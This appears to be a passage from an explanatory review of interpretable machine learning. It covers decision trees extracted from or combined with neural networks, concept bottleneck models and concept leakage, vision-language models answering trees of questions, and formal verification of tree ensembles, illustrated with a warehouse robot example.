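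Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, found that in networks with 100 units per layer, nearly every one of the 55,000 MNIST training images produced its own pattern of on and off units in the first layer. The equivalent tree therefore has nearly one leaf for each training image. Even if the network has just one such layer, a path through the tree can involve 100 tests, each on a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Following one path would show how the network handles one image but very little about how it handles others.

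The conversion replaces a compact description with an enormous one. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that in a related kind of network, M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the leaves share weights. Thirty units can therefore represent a tree with over a billion leaves.

Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, and that converting networks for images may still take too much time or memory. They use the trees more modestly, to explain a network's output one region at a time. Each leaf holds an exact formula whose weights show how much each input contributes to the output in that region. In tests where they knew the right answer, this method gave it and common post-hoc explanations did not. The formula for one region can help an engineer check an explanation, but it doesn't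 describe how the network behaves elsewhere.

### When a network contains a small tree

Some networks may compute the same function as a small tree, and extracting that tree would be useful. Koch and colleagues' proof implies that extraction is hard for a program that can only request the network's output for chosen inputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) shows that extraction can be much easier if the program also uses the network's internal activations.

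His theorem covers yes-or-no features and assumes that the network computes a decision tree. It also assumes that for each partial path starting at the root, such as "feature 3 is yes and feature 7 is no", some weighted sum of the network's activations equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The weights must not be too large. Researchers have found that networks often represent meaningful properties as weighted sums of this kind, but that doesn't establish that they do so for every partial path of a tree.

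The algorithm builds up paths one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty path.
2. Extend each path on the list by every possible condition.
3. Check whether a weighted sum of the activations can represent each extended path, and discard the path if not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the chosen depth.
5. Use dynamic programming to assemble the remaining paths into the tree that best matches the network.

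Boix-Adserà proves that a network without large weights can represent only a limited number of such paths, which keeps the list manageable. If all combinations of features are equally likely, the running time grows polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree. For other distributions of inputs, it also grows exponentially with the depth, so in those cases the method is fast only for shallow trees.

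Boix-Adserà tested this on random trees of depth two to five with 100 features. He trained a network to reproduce each tree and then tried to recover the tree from the network. At depth five, the algorithm checked about 540,000 paths out of a possible 2.5 billion. Four of the five recovered trees matched the originals on essentially all inputs, and the fifth matched on 97%.

These networks had learned small trees because Boix-Adserà trained them to. He notes that networks also learn functions that no small tree represents, and a network that recognises photographs has very likely learned such a function. Failing to extract a tree from it wouldn't prove this, though, since the network might compute a small tree but represent its paths in some other way.

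### Generating text with trees

Trees such as CART need a table, so someone has to turn text into columns first. One simple method counts how often each word occurs, but this loses word order. "Not bad, good" and "not good, bad" have the same counts. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) instead makes each split a plain-language question that a language model answers.

Gan and colleagues tried to use trees as the language model itself. Language models usually generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word, adding it to the text and repeating. In an autoregressive decision tree, a tree makes each prediction.

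A tree can compute much more if it is applied repeatedly and can use its previous answer each time. To find the parity of 20 bits, the tree can write "even" or "odd" after each bit. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so a tiny tree used 20 times can replace one with about a million leaves. Gan and colleagues prove that fairly small trees used this way can imitate any finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) and any computer program with fixed limits on memory and running time. These results show that suitable trees exist, but not whether a program could learn them from data.

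The experiments used a different design, with an ensemble of boosted trees. The program represented each word by 100 numbers and averaged these over the text so far, giving more weight to recent words. The trees predicted the 100 numbers for the next word, and the program chose the word whose numbers were closest. Gan and colleagues trained the ensemble on TinyStories, a collection of artificial stories in words that a child of three or four can understand. They then had several models continue 100 story openings for 20 words, and GPT-4 scored the continuations out of ten.

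| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble (0.3 million nodes) | 7.85 | 4.10 | 7.36 | 5.39 |
| Small neural network (1 million weights) | 4.42 | 2.70 | 6.32 | 3.65 |
| Larger neural network (33 million weights) | 7.80 | 6.87 | 9.10 | 7.65 |
| GPT-4 | 9.93 | 8.51 | 9.32 | 8.24 |

The trees clearly beat the smallest network, which is a surprisingly good result. Gan and colleagues call them comparable to the two larger models, but the scores support this only for grammar, and only against the network with 33 million weights. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high for creativity.

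The trees did worse on reasoning when they had only word representations. They got 53.2% right on puzzles like the one about Delbert and Delfina, where guessing would get 50%. The figure rose to 71.1% when Gan and colleagues gave them the internal outputs of GPT-2, an early neural language model, but the network had by then already done much of the useful processing.

The text-generating trees are also hard to read. Each split tests one of the 100 numbers that represent the averaged text, and these numbers usually have no meaning individually. Gan and colleagues built another version with 20 features, each named after a typical word such as "Lily". But most words affect several of these features, so a high value for "Lily" doesn't show that the name is in the text.

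Current language models can write working programs and long documents, far beyond 20 words of a children's story. Even recent work on readable language models relies on neural networks. For example, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) keeps a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and passes its predictions through a layer of explicit concepts.

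## Can a neural network perceive while a tree decides?

The warehouse robot's tree decides from distance and speed, and a neural network works out the distance from camera images. Researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for images in general, in which a network turns the pixels into a manageable number of quantities and a tree or another readable model decides from those. The designs use different quantities, which affects how much a person can check. In all of them, the steps from the pixels to the quantities remain opaque.

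### A tree in place of the last layer

A network that classifies images usually ends with a simple step. By then its earlier layers have turned the image into a list of numbers, x. The last layer holds a list of weights for each class, uses them to calculate a weighted sum of x, and picks the class with the highest sum. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, replaced only this last step with a tree, and called the result a neural-backed decision tree. Their program builds the tree from the weights of a trained network:

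1. Make each class a leaf with that class's weights.
2. Join the two leaves or groups with the most similar weights, and repeat until one group holds every class.
3. Give each group the average of its classes' weights.

At each split, the program compares the scores of the groups below it. A group's weights are the average of its classes' weights, so its score is the average of their scores. Suppose the classes are cat, dog, ship and lorry, and a photograph of a cat scores 4.0, 1.0, 3.0 and 2.6. The ordinary last layer would answer "cat", the class with the highest score. But the animals average 2.5 and the vehicles 2.8, so a tree that always follows the higher score goes to "vehicle" and then answers "ship".

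Wan and colleagues therefore preferred a version that multiplies the probabilities along every path, as a soft tree does. In the example, "animal" gets 43% and "cat" gets 95% of that, or 41% overall. "Vehicle" gets 57% and "ship" gets 60% of that, or 34%, so the answer is "cat". They also trained the network further, with a penalty for giving the correct leaf a low probability. This training is essential when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a tree built on a small network scored 61.9% without it and 77.1% with it.

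| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Tree, following one path | Tree, considering all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 82.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.7% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.2% | not reported | 76.6% |

Unlike the trees on raw pixels, these trees lose almost no accuracy. But the network does nearly all the computation, and the tree only regroups its scores. The small gain on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from the further training, since the retrained network with its ordinary last layer scored 82.9%. A reader can see that the network scored animals above vehicles, but the reason is in x and all the layers that computed it.

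The groups also have no names. Wan and colleagues guessed names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and tested each guess on kinds of object that the network had never seen. If a split separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side. It did so for 80 to 95% of such images. But the tree also sent 88% of seashore photographs, which contained no vehicles, to a group that the researchers described as vehicles with a blue background. In a tree built from a less accurate network, one group contained aeroplanes, cats and frogs.

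### How people responded to the explanations

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys that compared the tree's path with a saliency map. In the first, people saw explanations for three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Random guessing would succeed about 200 times, so the saliency maps seem to have misled people. The tree helped only a little, partly because the survey hid its final split, where about 37% of its errors occurred.

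The second survey used photographs so blurred that people classified only 27% of them correctly without help. Seeing both models' predictions and explanations raised their accuracy to 42.5%. Each model was right for 30% of the images, but 52% of responses agreed with the tree and only 28% with the model explained by a saliency map. Wan and colleagues treat this as an improvement in trust, but it looks more like a warning, because the tree's decision path made a prediction more persuasive without making it more likely to be right. In the third survey, 66% of those who chose between the two explanations preferred the tree's, rising to 74% for images the models had misclassified.

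### Comparing parts of an image with examples

In 2021, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert described prototype trees, which check at each split whether some part of an image resembles a learned example, or prototype, such as a red beak. A network divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. The closer the best-matching patch is to the prototype, the more weight the "yes" branch gets. After training, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training image, so people can see it as a picture.

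The picture shows which patch the test uses, but not how another patch must resemble it. A split with a picture of a red beak might depend on the beak's colour, its curve or the bright sky behind it. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) make the similar point in *CFM* that users have to investigate a prototype to work out what it means.

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) presents TreeICE, a program that breaks the internal activity of a bird-recognition network into 5 to 30 recurring patterns and illustrates each with the five photographs in which it is strongest. TreeICE then fits a CART tree to the strengths of the patterns. In one example, the first split tests for a pattern that the photographs suggest is a yellow body, and birds that have it are classified as Canada warblers. The tree's accuracy rose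 with depth up to about ten levels and then levelled off. Each tree had to distinguish only 4 to 14 of the dataset's 200 species.

TreeICE can imitate the network or learn directly from the true species names. Mutahar and Miller write that the network can be thrown away in the second case, but TreeICE still needs the layers that produce its patterns, so only the later layers can go.

### Deciding from named concepts

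Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Its neural network estimates named concepts from an image, such as "yellow body" and "hooked beak". A second part then chooses the bird's species using only these estimates, usually by a weighted sum, though a tree would work too. For the warehouse robot, the concepts might be "person ahead", "floor wet" and "load heavy". People can compare each estimate with the image, which they can't do with the numbers in x, but they can't see how the network arrived at the estimate.

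To train such a network, people have to label the concepts in many images. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, consider this too expensive for large datasets with many concepts. Newer models avoid this labeling by starting from CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, so that a picture of a sailboat lies near the word "sailboat".

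Wittenmayer and colleagues' model, CFM, learns 8,192 concepts from CLIP without labels. It describes each patch of an image with about 12 of them and names each concept after the closest phrase in a large vocabulary. Because the concepts belong to patches, CFM can also show where each one appears in the image. A weighted sum of the concepts classified 78.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.2% for a weighted sum of CLIP's own features. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the concepts scored 55.4% and CLIP's features 55.1%. Eight other concept-based models scored between 68.0% and 79.5% on ImageNet. One of them, SALF-CBM (2025), also locates its concepts in the image and scored 76.3%, though it uses a different network.

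The concepts make individual answers easier to explain, but the whole model is still very large, with more than eight million weights connecting 8,192 concepts to 1,000 classes. A short tree would be easier to read but could use only a few of the concepts. The concepts' names also aren't always right. People rated about 1,000 concepts by looking at the images that activated them most, and found more than half mostly or completely consistent. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the naming still needs improvement.

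### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose engineers train the robot's network to estimate "person ahead" and, at the same time, to help the tree choose the right action. In the training images, staff wear reflective vests and keep out of the robot's way, while visitors do neither. The network might learn to score staff at 0.97 and visitors at 0.88. Both scores correctly indicate a person, but the tree can split at 0.9 and treat the two groups differently. Someone who reads "person ahead > 0.9" would assume that the test concerns the network's confidence that a person is there, and would have no reason to suspect that the score depends on vests.

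One way to measure leakage is to fit the decision model twice, once on the true values of the concepts and once on the network's scores. Suppose 100 images all show a person, half of them staff and half visitors, and the task is to tell which. The true value of "person ahead" is "yes" every time, so no model that uses it alone can be right more than 50% of the time. If a model that uses the scores is right 90% of the time, the extra 40 points come from leakage. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because errors in the scores may cancel its advantage.

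The conditional mutual information I(s; y | c) measures leakage more directly. It is the amount of information that the scores s give about the answer y to someone who already knows the true concepts c, and it is zero when there is no leakage. In the example, scores that separated staff from visitors perfectly would leak one bit per image.

Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" would remove the difference between 0.97 and 0.88. If the network is trained on the concepts alone and the tree is fitted afterwards, training no longer rewards the network for encoding anything else. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because the network may still make different mistakes for staff and visitors, and a tree can exploit a pattern of mistakes across many concepts. Both can also reduce accuracy if the named concepts leave out something the decision needs.

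High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model bases its decisions on what its concepts' names mean. CFM's training rewards concepts whose strengths let a program reconstruct CLIP's internal numbers, so those strengths must retain most of what CLIP detected, whatever the concepts are called. A model can also answer correctly while listing wrong concepts, as in Nguyen and colleagues' example of a model that recognises a cat but includes "vehicle" among the concepts it found.

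### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Tree regularization is the compromise by Wu and colleagues that Barnett describes, in which the network still makes the decisions. They presented it in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). During training, the program minimises

error + λ × average path length,

where the path length is the number of splits that an input passes through in a tree fitted to imitate the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A program can only find the path length by fitting a new tree, and the result doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the path length from the weights of the first.

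In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) point out that training two linked networks takes much time and careful tuning. They propose a simpler penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, so that each unit depends on few features, and reduces duplication between units. The network's decision boundaries then tend to run parallel to the axes, as a tree's do. They report that the resulting trees are smaller and have higher fidelity to the network than those obtained with other penalties.

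In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a network with tree regularization had an AUC near 0.9 when the tree imitating it had an average path of 10 splits. Imitating an equally accurate network trained with common penalties on the size of the weights took a tree with paths of over 25 splits. They also applied the method to medical records, and *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) reports that an expert on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, said the trees helped him understand what the networks might be doing and decide whether to trust them. The method depends on inputs that people can read, such as medical records, because a tree that imitated a network on raw pixels would still test pixels.

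The tree the expert read was an imitation of the network. The commenter under Barnett's essay put the disagreement between the two at 10 to 15% of cases, or a fidelity of 85 to 90%. At 90% fidelity, the tree misstates the network's output for 1,000 of every 10,000 patients. These errors may also be concentrated in one group. If 5% of patients have a rare condition, the tree could misstate the network's output for all of them and still have a fidelity of 90%.

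A hospital could instead use the tree to make the decisions, which would make them readable, but it would then depend on the tree's own accuracy. If the network is right for 90% of patients and the tree agrees with it for 90%, the tree may be right for as few as 80%. The hospital could also run both and send the cases where they disagree to a doctor.

### Errors multiply along a path

Suppose a path has five questions, and a network answers each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five answers are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten questions it falls to 60%. To get all five right 95% of the time, the network needs 99% accuracy on each.

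The calculation assumes independent errors. If the network instead gets all five questions wrong on the same 5% of images because they are too blurred, 95% of images still reach the right leaf, just as they would with one question. Errors may also be much rarer for some types of question. A robot's speed sensor may almost never measure incorrectly whether v exceeds 1.5, so a tree that uses such measurements can be deep without losing much accuracy.

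### A tree of questions for a vision-language model

Models that take both images and text can answer a tree's questions directly. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Language models wrote four trees of plain-language questions, with one leaf per class, and people then checked and refined them. The trees cover 43 German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, the ten digits of MNIST, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 90 kinds of everyday object from MSCOCO.

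Three models classified between 850 and 1,000 images from each dataset in two ways. In direct prompting, the model was given the image and the full list of classes and chose one class. In the tree condition, it was given the image and one question at a time, each in a new conversation, and its answer determined the next question. The table gives the accuracy of direct prompting first and the tree second.

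| Dataset | GPT-4o | Qwen-VL Max | Llama 3.2 (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.1% / 57.7% | 47.1% / 24.6% | 37.1% / 33.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 91.5% / 34.6% | 94.4% / 29.3% | 59.3% / 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% / 76.0% | 77.6% / 56.6% | 36.7% / 16.4% |
| Everyday objects | 72.8% / 46.7% | 74.8% / 39.7% | 23.8% / 3.7% |

The tree did worse than direct prompting in all 12 pairings. Across all the tests, the tree alone was right in about 4% of cases, and direct prompting alone was right in about 34%. The tree also needed 2.5 to 6.3 times as many requests to the model. In tests on smaller samples, models that reasoned freely before answering beat the tree in 11 of the 12 pairings.

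The result for traffic signs is less certain than the others. Mesabah and colleagues tried up to ten wordings of the direct prompt, and the one used in the main comparison happened to be the best for all three models. With an average wording, Llama scored 16.6%, well below its result with the tree. When written descriptions of the classes and the image were added, the tree also won for Qwen-VL Max, by 52.3% to 49.0%. Effects like these are far too small to explain the 57-point gap for GPT-4o on digits.

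Mesabah and colleagues traced the losses to three sources. One is that models fail to see in an image what they know about its class. The researchers asked each model the questions on a class's path through the tree, first giving it only the class's name and then only an image. On average, GPT-4o answered 88.2% correctly from the name and 78.8% from the image. The gap was 9.5 points for GPT-4o, 12.6 for Llama and 13.8 for Qwen-VL Max. Llama answered every question about the CIFAR-10 classes correctly from their names, but only 57.7% from the images. The models sometimes lacked the knowledge too. GPT-4o did badly from the names of signs with arrows, because the names don't fully specify how the signs look.

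Another source of error is choosing a wrong branch, which permanently rules out the correct class. On traffic signs, the three models together chose correctly 87% of the time at the first question, then 75%, 76% and 87% at the next three. At those rates, only 43% of images would get through four questions without a mistake. Even short paths can greatly reduce accuracy. The digit tree needed an average of 2.5 questions per image, and GPT-4o answered 63% of its questions correctly from the image. At that rate, it would answer two questions in a row correctly about 40% of the time and three about 25%. The measured accuracy of 34.6% lies between these figures.

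The third source is the step that turns the model's reply into one of the permitted answers. Between 11% and 22% of paths, depending on the dataset, ended because the program couldn't match a reply to any permitted answer. Llama caused most of these failures, often by answering a yes-or-no question with a full sentence. A more lenient program raised the trees' accuracy by 1.5 to 5 points, but direct prompting was still far more accurate.

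Mesabah and colleagues also tested whether the trees did badly because the model never saw the full list of classes. Adding the list to each question changed GPT-4o's accuracy by −5 to +4 points, on small samples. The study can't show how much of the gap comes from the branching, since the two conditions also differ in their prompts and number of requests.

### Newer models still make visual mistakes

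GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, and Mesabah and colleagues give no version date for Qwen-VL Max. Current models see much better, but most of their remaining errors on easy questions are visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, though only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), and a robot's tree would depend on both kinds of judgement.

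The best models rarely gave wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Ordinary images should cause fewer errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. But at 97.8% per question, five independent answers would all be right only 89% of the time. Similarly, the five best models on the exam averaged about 97% on single tries, but only 86% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each.

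More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistent answers fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. If the perceptual part of a system misses a detail, a better decision procedure can't recover it.

### Recovering from a wrong answer

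A tree can consider all its paths instead of following only the likelier branch at each split. In neural-backed trees, this raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 64.4% to 67.7%, but a single path no longer explains the answer. In the cat example, the path to "cat" began with the less likely branch, so a reader needs the probabilities on the other paths to see why the tree chose it.

Another remedy is to keep several candidate paths and choose one at the end. Nguyen and colleagues' method descends a hierarchy of concepts, from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat", and at each level keeps the partial paths that best match the image. An early mistake therefore doesn't have to spread to every later level, which matters in a hierarchy as deep as the 14-level one they used for ImageNet. The method identified the correct concepts more reliably than the other readable methods in their tests, and increasing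 the number of paths from 1 to 32 took only a little more time. Mesabah and colleagues suggest similar backtracking for trees of questions but haven't tested it.

Designers can also choose questions that the network answers well. Standard methods for fitting trees favour splits that divide the classes evenly, but in the MYOPIA trees the models answered 81.6% of questions correctly at even splits and 88.2% at lopsided ones. The link is weak and comes from only four trees, but it suggests that the question that is most informative in theory may be a poor choice if the network can't answer it reliably. A tree for a robot could also have a third branch for "unsure" that leads to "stop", though the robot would then make more unnecessary stops.

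Named concepts also let a person correct the network's mistakes. If the network misses a person behind a shelf, an operator can set "person ahead" to "yes" and the tree will give a new answer. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made their models considerably more accurate. Wittenmayer and colleagues used the same kind of control on a captioning model. When they removed the concept "cake", the caption no longer mentioned the cake but still mentioned the drink beside it.

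Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. In the earlier example, a score of 0.88 for "person ahead" meant a visitor. An operator who raised it to 1, to confirm that somebody was there, would move it past the tree's split at 0.9, and the robot would treat the visitor as a member of staff. Correction also takes time and requires someone to notice the error. A doctor may have several minutes to check the concepts behind an X-ray reading, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second reaches a person 4 metres away in two seconds.

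## Can a tree's behaviour be proved safe?

An operator has no time to check each decision a moving robot makes, so engineers need to know in advance that the robot's decision tree can't give a dangerous answer. Tests can find dangerous answers but can't rule them out, because nobody can test every combination of distance and speed. Formal verification can rule them out by proving that a model meets a stated property on every input in a given range. For one small tree, the proof takes little more than comparing numbers.

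### Checking a single tree

Each leaf of the warehouse robot's tree covers a box of inputs and gives the same answer throughout it:

| Leaf | Distance d (metres) | Speed v (metres per second) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 2 | any | stop |
| B | above 2 | up to 1.5 | proceed |
| C | above 2, up to 5 | above 1.5 | slow down |
| D | above 5 | above 1.5 | proceed |

To check that the robot never proceeds in some region, a program searches the leaves that output "proceed" for one whose box overlaps the region. Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap on every feature.

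The rule "if d ≤ 3 and v > 1.5, never proceed" holds because leaf B covers only speeds up to 1.5 and leaf D covers only distances above 5, so neither leaf overlaps the region where the rule applies. These two comparisons are enough to prove the rule for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

The rule "if d ≤ 3, never proceed" fails because leaf B includes cases where d is above 2 but no more than 3 and v is at most 1.5, such as d = 2.5 and v = 1. These cases include every violation, so the engineers can see exactly what they would accept by keeping the tree. They may decide that the rule was too strict because a slow robot can pass a person at that distance. Otherwise, they can raise the first threshold from 2 to 3.

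The same boxes show how large a measurement error would have to be to change an answer. At d = 4 and v = 2, the robot slows down. To reach "stop", d has to fall by 2. To reach leaf D, d has to rise by slightly more than 1, and to reach leaf B, v has to fall by 0.5. If both errors are less than 0.5, the answer can't change. Metres and metres per second aren't comparable, so in practice a program rescales the features first. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a program can find this margin in one pass through the tree, in time proportional to the number of nodes. Even a tree with a million leaves, which is too large for a person to read, can be checked quickly.

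Any useful tree gives at least two different answers, so it has inputs where a small change alters the answer. For a robot 2.01 metres from a person, a change of one centimetre is enough. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, therefore check robustness only around chosen test cases. A proof for those cases doesn't extend to other inputs, whereas a proof that the tree obeys a rule like "if d ≤ 3 and v > 1.5, never proceed" covers every input in that region.

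### Why ensembles are harder

An input to an ensemble reaches one leaf in every tree, and the answer depends on the combination of leaves. Twenty-five trees of depth 10 have up to 2²⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁵. Many of these can't occur, since no input has d ≤ 2 in one tree and d > 5 in another, but it is difficult to find out which ones can. According to Chen and colleagues, Kantchelian and co-workers proved in 2016 that the general problem is NP-complete. It is therefore NP-hard, like finding the smallest tree, although a counterexample can be checked quickly once found. Wang and colleagues later showed the result largely holds even when each tree has only one split.

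Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a graph search. Each leaf of each tree becomes a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points in which every pair is joined. If a clique contains one leaf from each tree, some input reaches all of those leaves. This follows because a box is one range for each feature, and ranges on a line that overlap in pairs always share a value. It would not hold for every shape, since three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. The program discards leaves outside the region of interest, then looks for a clique whose leaves add up to a forbidden answer.

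For K trees with at most n leaves each and m features, the time grows in proportion to n^K or (2Kn)^m, whichever is smaller. For a hundred trees of the robot's size, with four leaves each and two features, the first expression is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, but the second is 800², or 640,000. Ensembles with few features are therefore manageable even if they have many trees.

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute a guaranteed bound rather than an exact result. Their program first adds up every tree's worst answer in the region, as if all of them could occur at once. If that total leaves the ensemble's answer unchanged, the answer is safe. Otherwise the program merges the trees in small groups, removes combinations that can't occur, and adds up the worst cases again. Stopping early may leave a safe input unproved but never produces a false proof. On HIGGS, a dataset from particle physics,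 the method took 1.3 seconds per case, compared with 68 minutes for an exact method, and the margin it guaranteed averaged 79% of the true one.

### Ensembles designed for checking

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, instead train only ensembles that are easy to check. Much of the difficulty in checking comes from errors that can each change one tree's vote but can't occur together. Suppose three trees vote on whether a motor's temperature is normal. The first votes "normal" above 10 °C, the second at 12 °C or below, and the third at 17 °C or below. If the true temperature is 11 °C and the sensor may be wrong by 2 degrees, a low reading can change the first tree's vote and a high reading can change the second's. No reading changes both, so the majority always votes "normal". A program that checked each tree separately would count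 two changed votes out of three and wrongly report that the majority could change.

Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble large-spread if thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than 2k apart, where k is the largest error allowed. An error in one feature can then affect at most one tree, so errors that make different trees misclassify an input involve different features and never conflict. For each tree, the program finds the smallest error that makes it misclassify the input. It then combines these errors, smallest first, until a majority of the trees are wrong, and checks whether the combined error exceeds k. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

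Ordinary random forests didn't meet the condition in these experiments, because their trees kept reusing the same thresholds. The training program therefore moves thresholds apart, which can reduce accuracy. With 101 trees, accuracy at telling handwritten 2s from 6s stayed at 99%, but accuracy at detecting malware fell from 98% to 88 or 89%.

The table gives running times from several experiments on different computers. VoTE (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's program) and SILVA check ordinary ensembles, and CARVE checks large-spread ones.

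| Task | Ensemble | Checker | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions, 3,000 test cases | 20 boosted trees, depth 5 | VoTE | 1 second |
| Vehicle collisions, 3,000 test cases | Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | VoTE | 42 minutes |
| Vehicle collisions, after training on noisy data | Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | VoTE | 14.8 hours |
| One image of a digit | 200 boosted trees | Chen and colleagues' method | 12.6 seconds |
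| About 4,200 images of 2s and 6s | Random forest, 101 trees, depth 6 | SILVA | 4 hours, with 190 images unsolved |
| About 4,200 images of 2s and 6s | Large-spread, 101 trees, depth 6 | CARVE | 129 seconds |

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees. If each feature can be wrong by up to k independently, as with separate sensors, checking takes time proportional to the ensemble's size. If all the errors share one overall limit, the checker has to work out which trees an attacker should target within it. This is like choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size, and the problem is NP-hard again despite the restriction. The restricted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones when errors were independent, and lost at most three percentage points when errors shared a limit. They were usually much faster to check. In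 one test on 500 images of clothing, the new checker took 4 seconds, while SILVA took 3,448 on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. But on digits with the smallest errors, SILVA took 1 second and the new checker took 13.

### Faults that accuracy doesn't reveal

In the vehicle task, the ensembles had to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. The most accurate random forest trained on clean data was right for 94.5% of test cases, but it stayed right for only 29.6% of cases when each input could vary by 0.05 on its rescaled range. Training on noisy copies of the data raised this robustness by up to 10.5 percentage points across the models. It also produced fuller trees, which took up to 21 times as long to check.

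In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021), Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later applied an improved VoTE to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's designers had calculated a huge table of advice, which other researchers compressed into 45 neural networks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained 45 ensembles of 200 boosted trees on examples of the networks' output, after replacing every example that broke any of ten written requirements. Each ensemble was more than 95% accurate, yet the checker found violations of four of the ten requirements, so clean training data had not been enough to make the models follow the rules everywhere. Most checks took about a second per ensemble, and the slowest took ten minutes. The ensembles were research prototypes and far from certified.

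Checking the robustness of a ReLU neural network exactly is NP-complete, as it is for ensembles. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes formal verifiers for networks as slow and restricted to small designs, though newer tools may do considerably better. A single tree has a more lasting advantage, because a program can always check it in time proportional to its size. Converting a network into an equivalent tree doesn't give it this advantage, because the tree can be enormous.

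### What a proof leaves out

All these proofs concern the numbers a model receives, which may be wrong. If the warehouse robot is moving at 1 metre per second and a person is 1.5 metres away, but the camera's network outputs 2.5 metres, the tree reaches leaf B and the robot proceeds, even though every proof about the tree remains valid.

Engineers can allow for such errors if they know how large the errors can be. If the reported distance is never more than 1 metre too high, a person within 2 metres always produces a reading of at most 3. The tree then needs to satisfy "if d ≤ 3, stop", but it slows down or proceeds at readings between 2 and 3 metres. Raising the first threshold to 3 solves this but causes unnecessary stops. If readings can also be 1 metre too low, the robot will sometimes stop for people 4 metres away.

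This approach requires a firm limit on the error, and neural networks used for perception rarely have one. If the network can output 6 metres for a person who is 1.5 metres away, an error of 4.5 metres, the robot has to stop at any reading up to 6.5 metres to be sure of stopping whenever someone is within 2 metres. If the network misses that person and reports someone at the far end of the aisle instead, no practical margin is large enough.

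Engineers can more easily estimate how often the network fails, but showing that failures are very rare takes many trials. After n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An illustrative table by Durand and colleagues allows a vision system to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. Showing that the system meets this limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss. For catastrophic errors, such as a wrong reading of the aircraft's pitch, the table allows one in a billion, and the test would take about three billion approaches. A proof about the tree removes one possible source of failure but does not reduce the number of trials the network needs.

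Even with perfect inputs, a proof covers only properties that someone has written down. A tree with one leaf that always outputs "stop" satisfies every rule of the form "never proceed when...". Calzavara and colleagues note the same problem with robustness, since a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. So the robot's specification also needs rules about when to move, such as "if d > 5, proceed". The robot's tree satisfies this rule because only leaves B and D cover distances above 5, and both output "proceed". Other missing requirements are harder to foresee, and people may notice them only by reading the model, as happened with the asthma rule.

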